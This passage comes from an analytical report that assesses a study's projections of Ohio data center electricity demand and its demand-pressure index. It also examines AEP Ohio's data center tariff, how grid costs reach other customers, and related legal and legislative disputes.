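Ohio manufacturers think the forecasts are too high. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association (2026) argues that AEP Ohio uses its tariff to raise the forecast it sends to PJM by more than 40% per data center. It also says that utilities have a financial incentive to forecast high demand, because customers pay for the equipment the utilities build. The association has an interest too, because its members are among those customers, and it is challenging the tariff in court.

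The dispute hardly matters for the study's figure, however. Going from 8.8 to 15 TWh takes about 1.2 GW of new capacity at a 58% load factor, which is about a fifth of the 5.6 GW that customers signed for under the tariff. Dividing the 5.6 GW by 1.4 to allow for the manufacturers' complaint would still leave 4 GW.

The contract totals don't show how much belongs to the six companies, and some of the largest projects clearly belong to others. Howland (2026) reports in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* that AEP's contracted large loads across all its states reached 84 GW in October 2026, mainly because of a 10.4 GW data center that SB Energy is developing in Ohio. This is probably the campus planned for the site of a former uranium enrichment plant in Piketon, where AEP Ohio (2026) expects power to start flowing in 2029.

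Running at full power all year, the 10.4 GW site would use 91 TWh, six times the study's figure for Ohio. It will use far less than that by 2030 if it doesn't get power until 2029. The study would count the site's electricity use only if one of the six companies took control of it.

### Estimates for all of Ohio's data centers

Two other projections cover every data center in the state. One is from a University of Virginia report, which projects that the industry's share of Ohio's energy consumption will rise from 5.3% to 10.9% by 2030, according to the public radio station WVXU. If these are shares of electricity sales, they come to about 8 TWh now and 16 TWh in 2030 if sales stay flat, or 19 TWh if sales grow 2.4% a year. The report lists more than 100 data centers in Ohio and 77 more on the way.

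The starting figure looks low. It covers all data centers, yet it is slightly below the Harvard-led estimate for 38 of them.

EPRI's announcement of its state-by-state scenarios doesn't include a figure for Ohio, but it lists eight states where data centers could exceed 20% of electricity use by 2030, and Ohio isn't one of them. This suggests that data centers in Ohio would use no more than 20% of the state's electricity, or 30 TWh based on 2024 sales. A total of 15 TWh for the six companies would be half that.

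### Is 15 TWh too high or too low?

The study's figure for Ohio looks low. The sites that the Harvard-led team counted used 8.8 TWh in the year to April 2025. At the 10% yearly growth that the Ohio State authors assume for existing sites, that becomes about 15 TWh in 2030, which would reach the study's figure even if the companies opened no new sites.

Two known projects make a low figure even less plausible. Meta was due to finish its 1 GW Prometheus data center in New Albany in 2026, and Amazon's site in AES Ohio's territory should reach 480 megawatts in its first phase. The table adds both projects to the Harvard-led estimate, using that team's lowest, central and highest load factors.

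| Electricity use in Ohio (TWh a year) | 48% load | 58% load | 70% load |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 38 sites, at their 2024–2025 level | 7.3 | 8.8 | 10.6 |
| Meta's Prometheus, at 1 GW | 4.2 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Amazon's site, at 480 MW | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Total, rounded | 14 | 16 | 20 |

The totals leave out the large sites the Harvard-led team couldn't verify, growth at the 38 sites, and any other projects the six companies might finish by 2030. They may count a little of Meta's load twice, if early parts of Prometheus were already among the 38 sites.

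The six companies could still use less than 15 TWh. Other operators may account for much of the 8.8 TWh, and both new sites could take longer to fill than planned. A shortage of transmission lines in central Ohio could also delay the rest. But several of these conditions would have to occur together, and growth at every other site would have to be weak.

A low 2024 baseline probably explains the shortfall in the study's Ohio figure. The study's 15 TWh for Ohio is about 5.6% of 267 TWh, the midpoint of its worldwide range. If Ohio had the same share in 2024, the study's starting load for the state was about 6.6 TWh, three-quarters of the Harvard-led estimate. The worldwide baseline of 118 TWh is low by a similar proportion compared with the roughly 150 TWh that company disclosures suggest.

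Turner's figure of "more than 15" TWh could mean 15.1 or 19. Chen and colleagues also write in the preprint that the pace of construction and company strategy could change a region's demand by up to 30%, which would put the top of Ohio's range at 19.5 TWh or more.

The six companies will probably pass 15 TWh in Ohio well before 2030. If electricity use at large sites in the state has grown 24% a year since the Harvard-led count, as Microsoft's total did in fiscal 2025, it will pass that level in 2027, or in 2028 at 15% a year. The state's total may already be above 17 TWh if the number of large sites in Ohio has more than doubled since the count, as Guidi told CBS News it has nationally, and the new sites are of similar size.

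## What the Electricity Demand Pressure Index measures

The index is the fraction of a region's yearly electricity that the six companies' data centers would use. Chen and colleagues divide the demand they project for a state or country by the supply they project for it in the same year, so a score of 0.20 means a fifth. The preprint gives this formula:

Index = yearly data center demand ÷ yearly electricity supply

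To get the supply in 2030, the authors take a region's generation in 2024 and extend it for six years at its average growth rate from 2019 to 2024:

Supply in 2030 = supply in 2024 × (1 + yearly growth rate)^6

### Ohio's score

Ohio power plants generated 142.7 TWh in 2024, according to EIA's *Ohio Electricity Profile 2024* (2025). If generation stayed at that level, the study's 15 TWh of data center demand would give a score of 0.105. The score would change only slightly with other growth rates.

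| Yearly growth in Ohio's generation | Supply in 2030 (TWh) | Score for 15 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| −1% | 134 | 0.112 |
| None | 143 | 0.105 |
| 1% | 152 | 0.099 |
| 2% | 161 | 0.093 |
| 4% | 181 | 0.083 |

These scores are close to Turner's "one-tenth" of retail sales because Ohio customers bought 153.7 TWh in 2024, only 8% more than the state's plants produced.

### Scores and thresholds

Ireland scores nearly 0.5 in the preprint, and Oregon and Virginia score above 0.25 in the abstract. Turner gives no scores but describes Oregon, Iowa and Ireland as high, Ohio as upper-middle and Texas as lower.

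"Upper-middle" is probably a rank. For the maps in the preprint, the authors sorted regions into quantiles, which are groups of equal size. Some regions always land in the top group, even if their scores are low, so Ohio can rank above most other places with a score of about 0.10.

The preprint also sets fixed thresholds at 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40. A score above 0.25 indicates possible exposure to moderate stress. Above 0.40, the authors expect high stress, and large sites could require their own transmission lines or extra investment to meet peak demand. Ohio's score is near 0.10. Based on the state's 2024 generation, it would reach 0.25 if the six companies used about 36 TWh a year there, more than twice the study's figure.

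### Do official guidelines support the thresholds?

Chen and colleagues write that the thresholds align with reliability guidelines reported by the IEA and EPRI, according to which industrial loads above 25% to 30% of generation capacity can affect a power system's reliability. But they don't name a document from either organization in that passage. The preprint's reference list has two IEA reports, *Energy and AI* and *Electricity Security 2021*, and nothing by EPRI.

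A 2024 EPRI report estimates that data centers made up about a quarter of Virginia's load in 2023, but that figure measures how much electricity they used, not how much a grid can take. The thresholds have no named source, so they look like the authors' own judgment.

Even if the guideline exists, it applies to capacity, the most that power plants can produce at one moment, not what they generate over a year. The preprint defines supply as "total net electricity generation or capacity," which mixes the two. Its regional figures are in terawatt-hours, so the authors probably used generation.

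Using capacity instead of generation would roughly halve the score. Ohio's plants have a summer capacity of 30.5 GW and would produce 267 TWh if they ran at full power all year, so 15 TWh of demand would score 0.056.

The guideline can also be converted into an index score. A quarter of Ohio's capacity is 7.6 GW. Data centers with that maximum draw would use 39 TWh a year and score 0.27 if they averaged 58% of it, as in the Harvard-led team's central estimate. That is close to the study's threshold, but only because Ohio's plants run at 53% of capacity on average. In a region with a lot of wind and solar power, where plants might average 35%, data centers with a maximum draw of a quarter of capacity would score 0.41, which is "high stress" rather than the "moderate stress" of the Ohio example.

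### How the supply figure can mislead

A growth rate calculated from two years is sensitive to anything unusual in either year. For example, a region with many hydroelectric dams that normally generates 60 TWh a year would score 0.25 with 15 TWh of data center demand. If 2024 were dry and generation fell to 54 TWh, the formula would project a further decline from that lower level, to 47.6 TWh in 2030, and the score would rise to 0.32. Oregon, one of the highest-scoring places, relies heavily on hydropower.

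The preprint's section on data sources describes a second method, which projects supply forward from 2023 using national energy plans and official growth rates for generating capacity. A plan might include large new plants that the 2019 to 2024 trend doesn't reflect. It isn't clear which method produced the published scores.

Data centers that generate their own power create another problem, because they can raise a region's score without taking anything from the grid. Suppose a region has 100 TWh of supply and 15 TWh of data center demand, and a company opens a campus that uses 10 TWh and generates all of it on site. The region's score rises from 0.15 to 0.23 if the supply figure includes the new plant, or to 0.25 if it doesn't. This could affect many regions if on-site generation grows as much as S&P Global expects.

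### Three regions with the same score

The index uses neither peak demand nor the reserve margin, which is the capacity left over at the peak as a percentage of peak demand. Planners look at both because a grid has to meet demand at every moment, including the hottest afternoon or coldest morning of the year.

The three regions in the example below have identical scores. Each generates 100 TWh a year, has 20 GW of power plants, and has data centers that use 15 TWh a year, or a steady 1.7 GW. The regions differ only in their summers and their grid connections to neighboring regions.

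| | Mild summers | Hot summers | Hot summers, with 3 GW of imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index score | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Peak demand from other customers (GW) | 14.0 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Peak demand with data centers (GW) | 15.7 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Power available at the peak (GW) | 20.0 | 20.0 | 23.0 |
| Reserve margin | 27% | −1% | 14% |

The region with mild summers has plenty of spare capacity. The region with hot summers and no imports can't meet its peak demand, although it had an 8% margin before the data centers arrived. Imports solve the problem if neighboring regions have spare power on the same afternoon.

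The index can also exaggerate the burden at the peak. Data centers run day and night, so their share of demand is smaller on the hottest afternoon than over the whole year. In the regions with hot summers, they use 15% of yearly generation but only about 8% of the power at the peak. Their share would be even smaller if they could cut their use for a few hours. The Salata Institute's *Making room for data centers without derailing the energy transition* (2026) describes research into whether smarter siting and this kind of flexibility could make room for more data centers. The same article mentions waits of years in the interconnection queue, where projects wait for utilities to check whether the grid can handle them. The index does not account for the length of these waits.

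Data centers cause some problems that have little to do with how much electricity they use in a year. Sudden swings in their power draw, for example, barely affect the yearly total. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, issued its highest-level alert about data centers, according to ARI's *Information is Power* (2026). NERC was concerned about the type of load as well as its size.

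Cai, one of the study's authors, acknowledged to Turner that the index doesn't capture seasonal demand, transmission bottlenecks or connection delays. Turner adds that even if a state has enough electricity over a whole year, its local power lines may not be able to deliver it where and when a data center needs it.

### Texas

Texas scores low mainly because it generates so much electricity, more than 500 TWh a year. Data center demand of 15 TWh would give it a score below 0.03, less than a third of Ohio's. According to the preprint's abstract, diversified systems such as those in Texas and Japan can absorb new loads more effectively.

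But demand in Texas is growing unusually fast. According to GridBeyond's *data center power demand driving fossil generation says eia*, the US Energy Information Administration expects load on ERCOT, the grid that covers most of the state, to grow by an average of 10% a year between 2025 and 2027. It expects load on PJM, the grid that includes Ohio, to grow by 3% a year, and total US demand to grow by 1.9% in 2026 and 2.5% in 2027.

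*AI for AI* (2026), a Princeton study of how to expand the grid for data centers, reports a 2025 ERCOT forecast that data centers would add 33 GW of demand. If they drew 58% of that on average, they would use about 168 TWh a year, about 30% of what Texas generates now. That would be above the Ohio State study's threshold for moderate stress. The index score for Texas is much lower because the index covers only six companies, and many of the planned sites belong to other developers.

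Texas's grid is also mostly isolated, so the state can import less power from its neighbors than most states can, and little during a heat wave. BGR's *This New Study Shows That US Data Centers Use More Power* argues that the grid can't support all the connection requests it has received, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because many of the requests are speculative. Developers plan roughly 100 GW of data centers in Texas, about three times ERCOT's own forecast.

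The low score may still be right about the six companies, which could build a lot in Texas without using a large share of the state's electricity. But it is a poor guide to whether the Texas grid is under pressure, because the index ignores growth in other customers' electricity use.

### Ohio and Virginia share a grid

The study gives Ohio and Virginia separate scores, but both states are on PJM's grid, so a power plant in Ohio can help supply a data center in Virginia.

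Virginia's utilities imported a net 50.1 TWh from other states in 2023, or 36% of the state's supply, according to Southwest Ledger's *Half of America’s states produce more electricity than they use*. The total supply was therefore about 139 TWh, of which in-state plants generated about 89 TWh. A score of 0.25 based on generation would be 0.16 based on total supply.

This might explain why the preprint's abstract lists Virginia as a high-scoring place, but Virginia isn't among the three that Turner names. If the authors switched from generation to total supply, Virginia's score would have dropped sharply. However, the preprint was inconsistent about Virginia even before any switch, so the state may just have been a borderline case.

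The next table applies the formula to the electricity that large data centers in the two states already use, as estimated by the Harvard-led team and reported by Tom's Hardware. The generation figures are from 2024 for Ohio and 2023 for Virginia.

| | Large data centers (TWh) | Generation (TWh) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 8.8 | 143 | 0.06 |
| Virginia | 21.4 | 89 | 0.24 |
| Both states together | 30.2 | 232 | 0.13 |

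Treating Ohio and Virginia as one region doubles Ohio's score and nearly halves Virginia's, even though no data center or power plant has changed. The combined score is more realistic for judging whether there will be enough generation, but the two-state region is still too narrow because plants in Pennsylvania, West Virginia and other states feed the same grid.

*Open Energy Outlook for the United States*, which models data centers' effects on the grid, finds that when demand rises in the part of PJM that includes much of Virginia, coal and gas plants meet most of the increase, and many of those plants are elsewhere in PJM. In the model, Virginia's area imports gas power from the eastern part of the grid and coal power from the western part. As a result, carbon dioxide emissions in the western part rise from 0.42 to 0.48 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Ohio lies within these exporting areas, so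 its plants could be generating more power for data centers that don't count toward its score.

Ohio, which already uses more electricity than it generates, may also need to import more. João Ferreira, acting director of the University of Virginia's Center for Economic and Policy Studies, told the public radio station WOSU that the state should be able to keep up with data center demand by buying power from other states, probably at higher cost. If Ohio and Virginia both plan to rely on the rest of PJM, they could compete for the same power on hot afternoons, which separate state scores wouldn't show.

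A state can also be too large a region for one score to describe. PJM's *2024 Ohio State Infrastructure Report* (2025) forecasts that over the next ten years, summer peak demand will grow by 0% to 6.9% a year and winter peak demand by 0% to 8.2%, depending on the part of Ohio. At 6.9% a year, demand nearly doubles in ten years. According to Ohio Cooperative Living, three data centers in one cluster near New Albany each draw more power than most of the state's electric cooperatives do at their peak. A statewide score of 0.10 is an average of places with almost no new demand and places with a great deal of it.

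### Ireland

Ireland is the best place to test the index because its statistics office, the CSO, publishes data centers' electricity use from meter readings. The source data don't list data centers separately, so the CSO identifies them using known operators' names, industry reports and checks on the largest customers. The CSO may miss a few, but its figures are much stronger evidence than estimates based on floor area or capacity.

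Irish data centers used 7.66 TWh in 2025, up 10% from 6.97 TWh in 2024, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres accounted for 23% of all Ireland's electricity usage last year* (2026). That was 23% of the country's metered electricity, up from 5% in 2015. Ireland is therefore already close to the study's threshold for moderate stress, although the 23% figure includes every operator and is a share of consumption.

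The preprint's score of nearly 0.5 for 2030 looks too high, for two reasons. First, the study projects that the six companies will use more than 15 TWh in Ireland, about twice the 7.66 TWh that all Irish data centers used in 2025. Even if the six companies accounted for all of that 7.66 TWh, their use would have to grow by over 14% a year to match the projection. At 2025's growth rate of 10%, all Irish data centers together would use only 12.3 TWh in 2030.

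The second reason is supply. If the six companies use only slightly more than 15 TWh, a score of nearly 0.5 implies that Ireland's projected supply is a little over 30 TWh. But total metered consumption was already 31.9 TWh in 2024, according to the Irish Examiner's *Ireland’s data centres now consume more than a fifth of national electricity* (2025), and about 33 TWh in 2025. The study's supply figure may leave out imports, or the growth rate from 2019 to 2024 may have been very low.

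If Ireland's total electricity consumption grows 4% a year, it will be about 40 TWh in 2030. Data centers would then use roughly 30% of it if they keep growing at their recent rate, or 37% if the six companies reach 15 TWh. Either share is above 0.25 and probably among the highest in the world, so Ireland belongs near the top of the ranking, but not clearly in the "high stress" group above 0.40.

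Ireland has also restricted new grid connections for data centers, particularly around Dublin. The study's growth rates are the same everywhere and don't fall when a region runs short of power. If a country responds to pressure on its grid by refusing connections, some of the projected demand will move elsewhere. A high score can therefore be a sign that the projected data centers won't open there.

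### The case for a simple first screen

Despite these problems, a yearly ratio has practical advantages. Governments publish yearly generation for every US state and most countries, while hourly demand and transmission limits are much harder to compare across borders. The ratio also doesn't depend on the connection requests that ITIF considers inflated.

Yearly energy use also matters because it determines how much fuel power plants burn and how much electricity utilities have to buy. A region can have enough capacity to meet peak demand and still need much more gas to run its plants for longer.

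The index identifies places where data centers already use a large share of electricity. Their share of Oregon's electricity use rose from about 3% in 2015 to about 23% in 2025, according to analyses cited by Grist, and they accounted for about 96% of the growth in the state's electricity sales from 2020 to 2025. In Iowa, the large sites in the Harvard-led count used electricity equivalent to 13.1% of retail sales. This agreement isn't much of a test of the study's projections, though, because the study assigns most of the 2030 load to places where the companies had campuses in 2024.

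Low and medium scores are less reliable, as Texas and, even more clearly, Virginia show. Data centers could use as much as 59% of Virginia's electricity by 2030 in EPRI's latest scenarios, according to Energy Central's *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, yet Turner doesn't list the state among the places with particularly high pressure. A planner could use a high score as a reason to examine a region more closely, but shouldn't skip a region because its score is low.

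Counting every operator's data centers would probably improve the index more than any change to the formula, because a power line or generator is under the same strain whether the electricity goes to Amazon or to a company outside the study. The next step would be to replace yearly totals with the demand expected in the hour when the grid is most strained. *AI for AI* reports that grid operators and utilities across the Midwest, Southeast, Southwest and Texas expect data centers to raise peak demand by 20% to 40% or more over the next decade, so many of them already make the forecasts that such an index would need.

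## What the authors recommend, and who pays in Ohio

Cai told Turner that utilities should include large data center loads directly in their long-term demand forecasts, and should coordinate power plants, transmission lines and grid connections with the data centers they expect. Katchova added that the effect on households, farms and businesses depends partly on whether data centers pay for the infrastructure they need.

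The study doesn't calculate anyone's electricity bill, as Turner points out, and it couldn't because its equations contain no prices or grid costs. Katchova's warning that other customers might pay more is a general point about electricity rates, not a result of the projections.

### Planning for demand that may not arrive

Chen and colleagues argue in the preprint that forecasters who treat data centers as ordinary commercial customers may underestimate both peak demand and its concentration in a few places. They also want governments to make tax and zoning breaks conditional on companies buying renewable power, spreading out their sites and contributing to the grid, though they don't specify how much or in what form.

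The planning advice is sensible, but Ohio's utilities already report large new loads to PJM, the regional grid operator. Deciding which projects to count is harder. A forecast that is too high costs money before any data center opens, because PJM buys generating capacity in advance and utilities build lines to meet expected demand. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association says AEP Ohio's forecasts are already raising capacity and transmission costs in this way, according to Utility Dive.

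The association complains that a new tariff raises the forecast by more than 40% per data center. That figure probably comes from a change in how much of developers' requested capacity AEP counts. AEP used to count 60%, but in September 2025 it counted 85%, the new tariff's minimum payment level, which is about 42% more. AEP applied the 85% to 13.0 GW of projects under study and got 11.1 GW, starting in 2031.

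The manufacturers have a point, since a minimum payment doesn't predict how much power a site will draw. Customers also ended up signing contracts for only 5.6 GW, 85% of which is 4.8 GW. AEP Ohio told Utility Dive it was changing its forecasts to include only load that data center owners had signed for.

### How the costs reach other customers

Charging a data center for a line that serves only that site is fairly easy. The costs of the wider transmission network are harder to assign, and all consumers have historically shared them, according to *Quick Facts*, a fact sheet from the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state agency that represents residential utility customers.

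The agency is contesting transmission charges for a project with about $1.1 billion of new high-voltage lines. Ohio consumers might have to pay up to 60% of that, or about $660 million. If they paid it all in one year, in proportion to their electricity use, a typical home would owe about $39 to $52. Utilities recover such costs over decades, with a return for investors, so a home would pay much less each year but more in total.

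Households can't avoid AEP Ohio's basic transmission charge by choosing another electricity supplier. The Ohio Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2025, according to Court News Ohio's *Court Rejects Challenge to AEP Ohio Electric Service Plan*.

Capacity prices are the least visible way that data centers raise other customers' costs. PJM holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available when demand peaks, and buyers in the same area pay the same price per megawatt. Suppose customers need 100,000 megawatts at $100 per megawatt per day, at a cost of $3.65 billion a year. New data centers then need another 5,000 megawatts, and the price rises to $150 because supply is tight. The data centers pay $274 million a year for their own capacity. The other customers now pay $5.48 billion a year, 50% more for the same capacity.

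Wholesale energy prices work similarly from hour to hour. The most expensive plant needed in a given hour generally sets the price, so extra demand can raise what all buyers pay if a more expensive plant has to run.

The remaining risk is stranded equipment, meaning lines and substations that a utility builds for customers who leave early or never arrive. The utility normally still recovers the cost, so its other customers pay more.

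### How a data center can lower other customers' bills

A new data center also helps pay for the existing grid, much of which costs the same no matter how much power it carries. Whether other customers gain depends on how much new equipment the data center needs and whether it uses, or at least pays for, the capacity it requested.

In the invented example below, a utility spends $1 billion a year on its grid and divides the cost evenly over 10,000 megawatts of demand. A data center then contracts for another 1,000 megawatts.

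| What the data center does | Added grid cost (million $ a year) | Other customers pay (million $ a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't come | 0 | 1,000 |
| Uses all 1,000 MW | 60 | 964 |
| Uses all 1,000 MW | 150 | 1,045 |
| Uses 200 MW, with no minimum payment | 60 | 1,039 |
| Uses 200 MW but pays for 650 MW | 60 | 995 |
| Uses 200 MW but pays for 850 MW | 60 | 977 |
| Uses 200 MW but pays for 850 MW | 150 | 1,060 |

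A minimum payment turns a loss for other customers into a gain when the added equipment is cheap. It can't when serving the data center costs more per megawatt than the existing grid does, because all customers share the extra cost.

In its quarterly results, AEP Ohio's parent company says it expects new large customers to offset up to $16 billion of costs for residential customers by sharing fixed costs (AEP, 2026). Contracts require the large customers to pay whether or not they use the power. But the $16 billion figure is for AEP's vertically integrated utilities, which own both power plants and wires. Ohio customers choose their own electricity suppliers, so the figure is not evidence about bills in the state.

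### AEP Ohio's data center tariff

Ohio's main protection against these costs is the large-load tariff that the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) ordered on July 9, 2025, in case 24-508-EL-ATA. AEP Ohio had applied for it in May 2024. The law firm Vorys sets out the terms in a client alert, *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who is covered | New data centers above 25 MW, existing ones that expand by more than 25 MW, and cryptocurrency mines in mobile units |
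| Minimum monthly payment | Demand charges on up to 85% of contracted capacity, compared with 65% before |
| Contract length | Up to four years of ramp-up, then at least eight more years |
| Leaving early | A fee of three years' minimum charges, available only after the fifth year following ramp-up |
| Canceling, or delaying by more than 12 months | The customer repays all construction costs |
| Collateral | Higher for companies without strong credit ratings and large cash reserves |

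A data center that contracts for 100 megawatts and uses only 40 must therefore pay demand charges on as much as 85 megawatts. The 85% applies to capacity, so the data center doesn't have to buy 85% of a year's electricity, although news stories often describe the rule as payment for 85% of the energy a site reserves.

Paying the exit fee could save a customer money only if its contract is longer than eight years, the shortest term. A customer on an eight-year contract can leave after five years by paying three years of minimum charges, which is the same as the minimum for the three years remaining. If it leaves later, the fee is more than the minimum charges still due.

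The tariff gives data centers some flexibility. A site with its own generators can contract for less grid capacity if it has equipment that instantly cuts its load when needed. Customers can also ask AEP Ohio to try to transfer up to a quarter of their capacity to someone else. In April 2026, PUCO also approved a minimum monthly customer charge for new data centers, according to WVXU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026).

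### What the tariff doesn't reach

About two-thirds of AEP Ohio's contracted data center load predates the tariff. Vorys says the new terms apply to data centers that are not "grandfathered," so the older contracts presumably keep their weaker terms unless the sites expand.

The tariff also doesn't stop data centers from raising capacity and energy prices. A regional market sets these prices, so a data center in Virginia can raise them for a household in Columbus. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), not PUCO, regulates PJM's market rules.

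FERC has approved a special auction to buy capacity for data center demand. WVXU's *Could a special auction drive up your power costs?* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Consumers' Counsel was asking FERC to reconsider, arguing that Ohio families could pay excessive costs.

PUCO has fixed a smaller problem with default service, which utilities provide to customers who don't choose a supplier. The utility buys power for all of these customers together, so a large data center that suddenly returned to the service could raise the price for the others. Under an order of August 5, 2026, data centers must give AEP Ohio 180 days' notice before returning, and the utility will buy their power separately and charge them the whole cost (PUCO, 2026). Data centers that stay with their own suppliers still buy from the same wholesale market as everyone else.

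Contract length is another limit, because transmission lines last much longer than a 12-year contract. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AES Ohio Plan Is Risk-Shifting, Not Protection* (2026) gives an example from AES Ohio's proposed tariff. The association's consultant, John Seryak, calculated that AES Ohio could recover $2.77 billion over 40 years for transmission tied to two data center projects. The data centers would owe about $1.4 billion over 12 years, leaving $1.37 billion that other customers might have to pay.

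This example is close to a worst case because it assumes that both data centers stop paying after 12 years and no new customer uses the lines. Still, it shows why a 12-year contract can protect customers well if a project fails early but poorly if it closes in its fifteenth year.

### The challenge in the Ohio Supreme Court

The manufacturers' association appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court in November 2025, asking it to overturn PUCO's approval of the AEP Ohio tariff. By late March 2026 the parties were filing briefs in case 2025-1458. Meanwhile, the tariff stayed in force, and AEP Ohio signed contracts under it.

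PUCO (2025) lists two rival settlements from October 2024, both with support from outside the technology industry. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the Consumers' Counsel, Walmart and others signed the one that PUCO adopted. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the manufacturers' energy group signed the other. The Consumers' Counsel says the second settlement would have shifted more costs onto residential customers.

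The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *OMA Takes PUCO to Ohio Supreme Court Over Discriminatory Energy Tariff* (2025) argues that AEP Ohio's data center tariff discriminates against heavy electricity users and relies on speculative concerns. The group fears that a utility allowed to single out data centers could do the same to factories. It also says AEP Ohio gave regulators no concrete evidence for the 30 GW of possible new demand, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026).

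The 30 GW was speculative, since less than a fifth of it led to signed contracts. But PUCO also had firmer evidence. Kamran Ali, an AEP transmission executive, testified that central Ohio's peak demand was about 4 GW in 2023 and that data centers had already signed agreements for another 4 GW by 2030, according to News From The States. That would double the region's peak in seven years, which is reason enough for special terms even if none of the other projects goes ahead.

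The discrimination argument is harder to dismiss, because a factory that requests 200 megawatts and then closes leaves the same unused lines behind as a data center would. A rule for every new customer above a certain size would avoid the unequal treatment, although data centers differ from factories in the number and size of their requests. AEP replies that the contracts protect the association's members by preventing stranded costs, according to Mahoning Matters' *Ohio Manufacturers' Association challenges new utility billing for data centers*.

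An expert witness for the manufacturers testified that the tariff could create "several billion dollars in new costs," according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025). That could happen if guaranteed payments encouraged AEP to build too much. But the tariff has made developers drop weak projects, which reduces the need to build.

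The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Columbus, also wants the court to reverse the tariff. Its *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) argues that the tariff treats promising customers as liabilities, and that utilities should instead design rates to attract large, flexible loads. The institute expects the tariff to leave residential customers paying for infrastructure.

Its case for flexibility is strong, because a data center that can cut its use for a few hours at the peak needs less new equipment. The tariff only partly rewards this. It is less clear that the tariff has kept data centers away, because AEP Ohio had already stopped signing up new ones in March 2023 and PUCO's order required it to start again. The Consumers' Counsel responds to all the challengers that the customers who cause a cost should pay it, according to Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court*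 (2026).

### Estimates of the effect on prices

A modeling study led by North Carolina State University projects that data center growth will raise US electricity prices by an average of 6% to 29% by 2030, with Ohio among the most affected areas. Innovation Ohio, a progressive policy group, has estimated the cost to households at $70 a month.

An actual Ohio bill helps compare the two. Duke Energy Ohio wants to raise a typical household's bill by $8.30 a month, or 4.5%, according to WCPO's *Duke Energy seeks $90 million electric rate increase as customers push back*, which puts the current bill at about $184 for 1,000 kilowatt-hours. If the model's percentages applied to that whole bill, it would rise by $11 to $53 a month. Innovation Ohio's $70 would be a 38% increase, well above the model's range, so it is better read as a bad case than a typical one.

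The Ohio Consumers' Counsel and other state advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction to avoid $5 billion to $10 billion in data center capacity costs, according to the Counsel's *The Cost of Your Cloud*. The federal watchdog for the market had made similar recommendations.

Estimates like this measure how much less an auction would cost buyers without data center demand. But data centers aren't the only cause of higher prices, because the same demand would raise prices less if there were more new power plants.

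Recent bills are weaker evidence of data centers' effect on prices. The supply part of many Ohio consumers' bills rose by 10% to 35% in June 2025, according to the Consumers' Counsel, but fuel costs and plant closures can also raise supply prices. Other increases have little to do with data centers. Duke attributes much of its requested rate increase to stronger poles and wires, substation upgrades and more expensive equipment.

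AEP Ohio said its April 2026 settlement would cut average bills by more than $1 a month, but the Ohio Environmental Council calculated that bills could rise by an average of $10.28 a month by 2028 if the utility spent everything PUCO had approved. WVXU reports that AEP Ohio was using $82 million it already owed customers to lower the bills, so both estimates could be right for different years.

### The companies' promise to pay their own way

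The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, told News From The States that the industry is committed to paying its "full cost of service." Large technology companies made a similar promise in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House in 2026. PUCO's chair, Jenifer French, cited the pledge when the commission issued its August order on default service.

The value of the promise depends on what "full cost" includes. In the capacity example above, the data centers pay for every megawatt they use, but other customers still pay $1.8 billion more. A company could keep a promise to pay for its own power and grid connection without covering any of that increase. If it also brought new power plants into service at the same time as its data centers, that would limit the rise in prices for everyone.

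Five data center owners, including Meta, Amazon and Google, will also give $18 million over five years to a fund for AEP Ohio customers who are behind on their bills, according to Statehouse News Bureau's *Data centers donate to AEP Ohio bills fund* (2026). AEP estimates that each $1 million helps about 2,000 families, so $18 million would help about 36,000. More than 200,000 residential customers are at least 30 days late.

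### Tax breaks and pending bills

Ohioans can also pay for data centers through taxes. The state exempts the materials used to build them from all sales tax. Lawmakers tried to end the exemption in the 2026–2027 budget, but Governor Mike DeWine overruled them, according to WVXU's *Ohio House bill would extend data center tariff to rest of state* (2026). The Chamber of Commerce says ending it would reduce investment by 35% and revenues by $500 million by 2030. Chen and colleagues recommend attaching conditions to the exemption, a compromise between ending it and leaving it unchanged.

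Eight data center bills were pending in the legislature in April 2026, according to the Consumers' Counsel. Senate Bill 374 would ban new tax exemptions, and Senate Bill 381 would require PUCO's approval before a large data center connects to the grid. Others deal with water use and with secrecy agreements signed by local officials. Bills that haven't passed by the end of 2026, when the legislature's two-year session ends, will lapse.

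House Bill 706 would do the most about electricity costs. Its sponsors, Republican David Thomas and Democrat Tristan Rader, want data centers across the state to sign contracts like AEP Ohio's, with minimum payments, exit fees and, where needed, collateral. The bill would also ban utilities from shifting data centers' costs onto other customers. That ban could work for a new substation, because a utility can trace its cost to one site, but it would be much harder to apply to a higher regional capacity price, which raises every customer's bill without any utility shifting costs.
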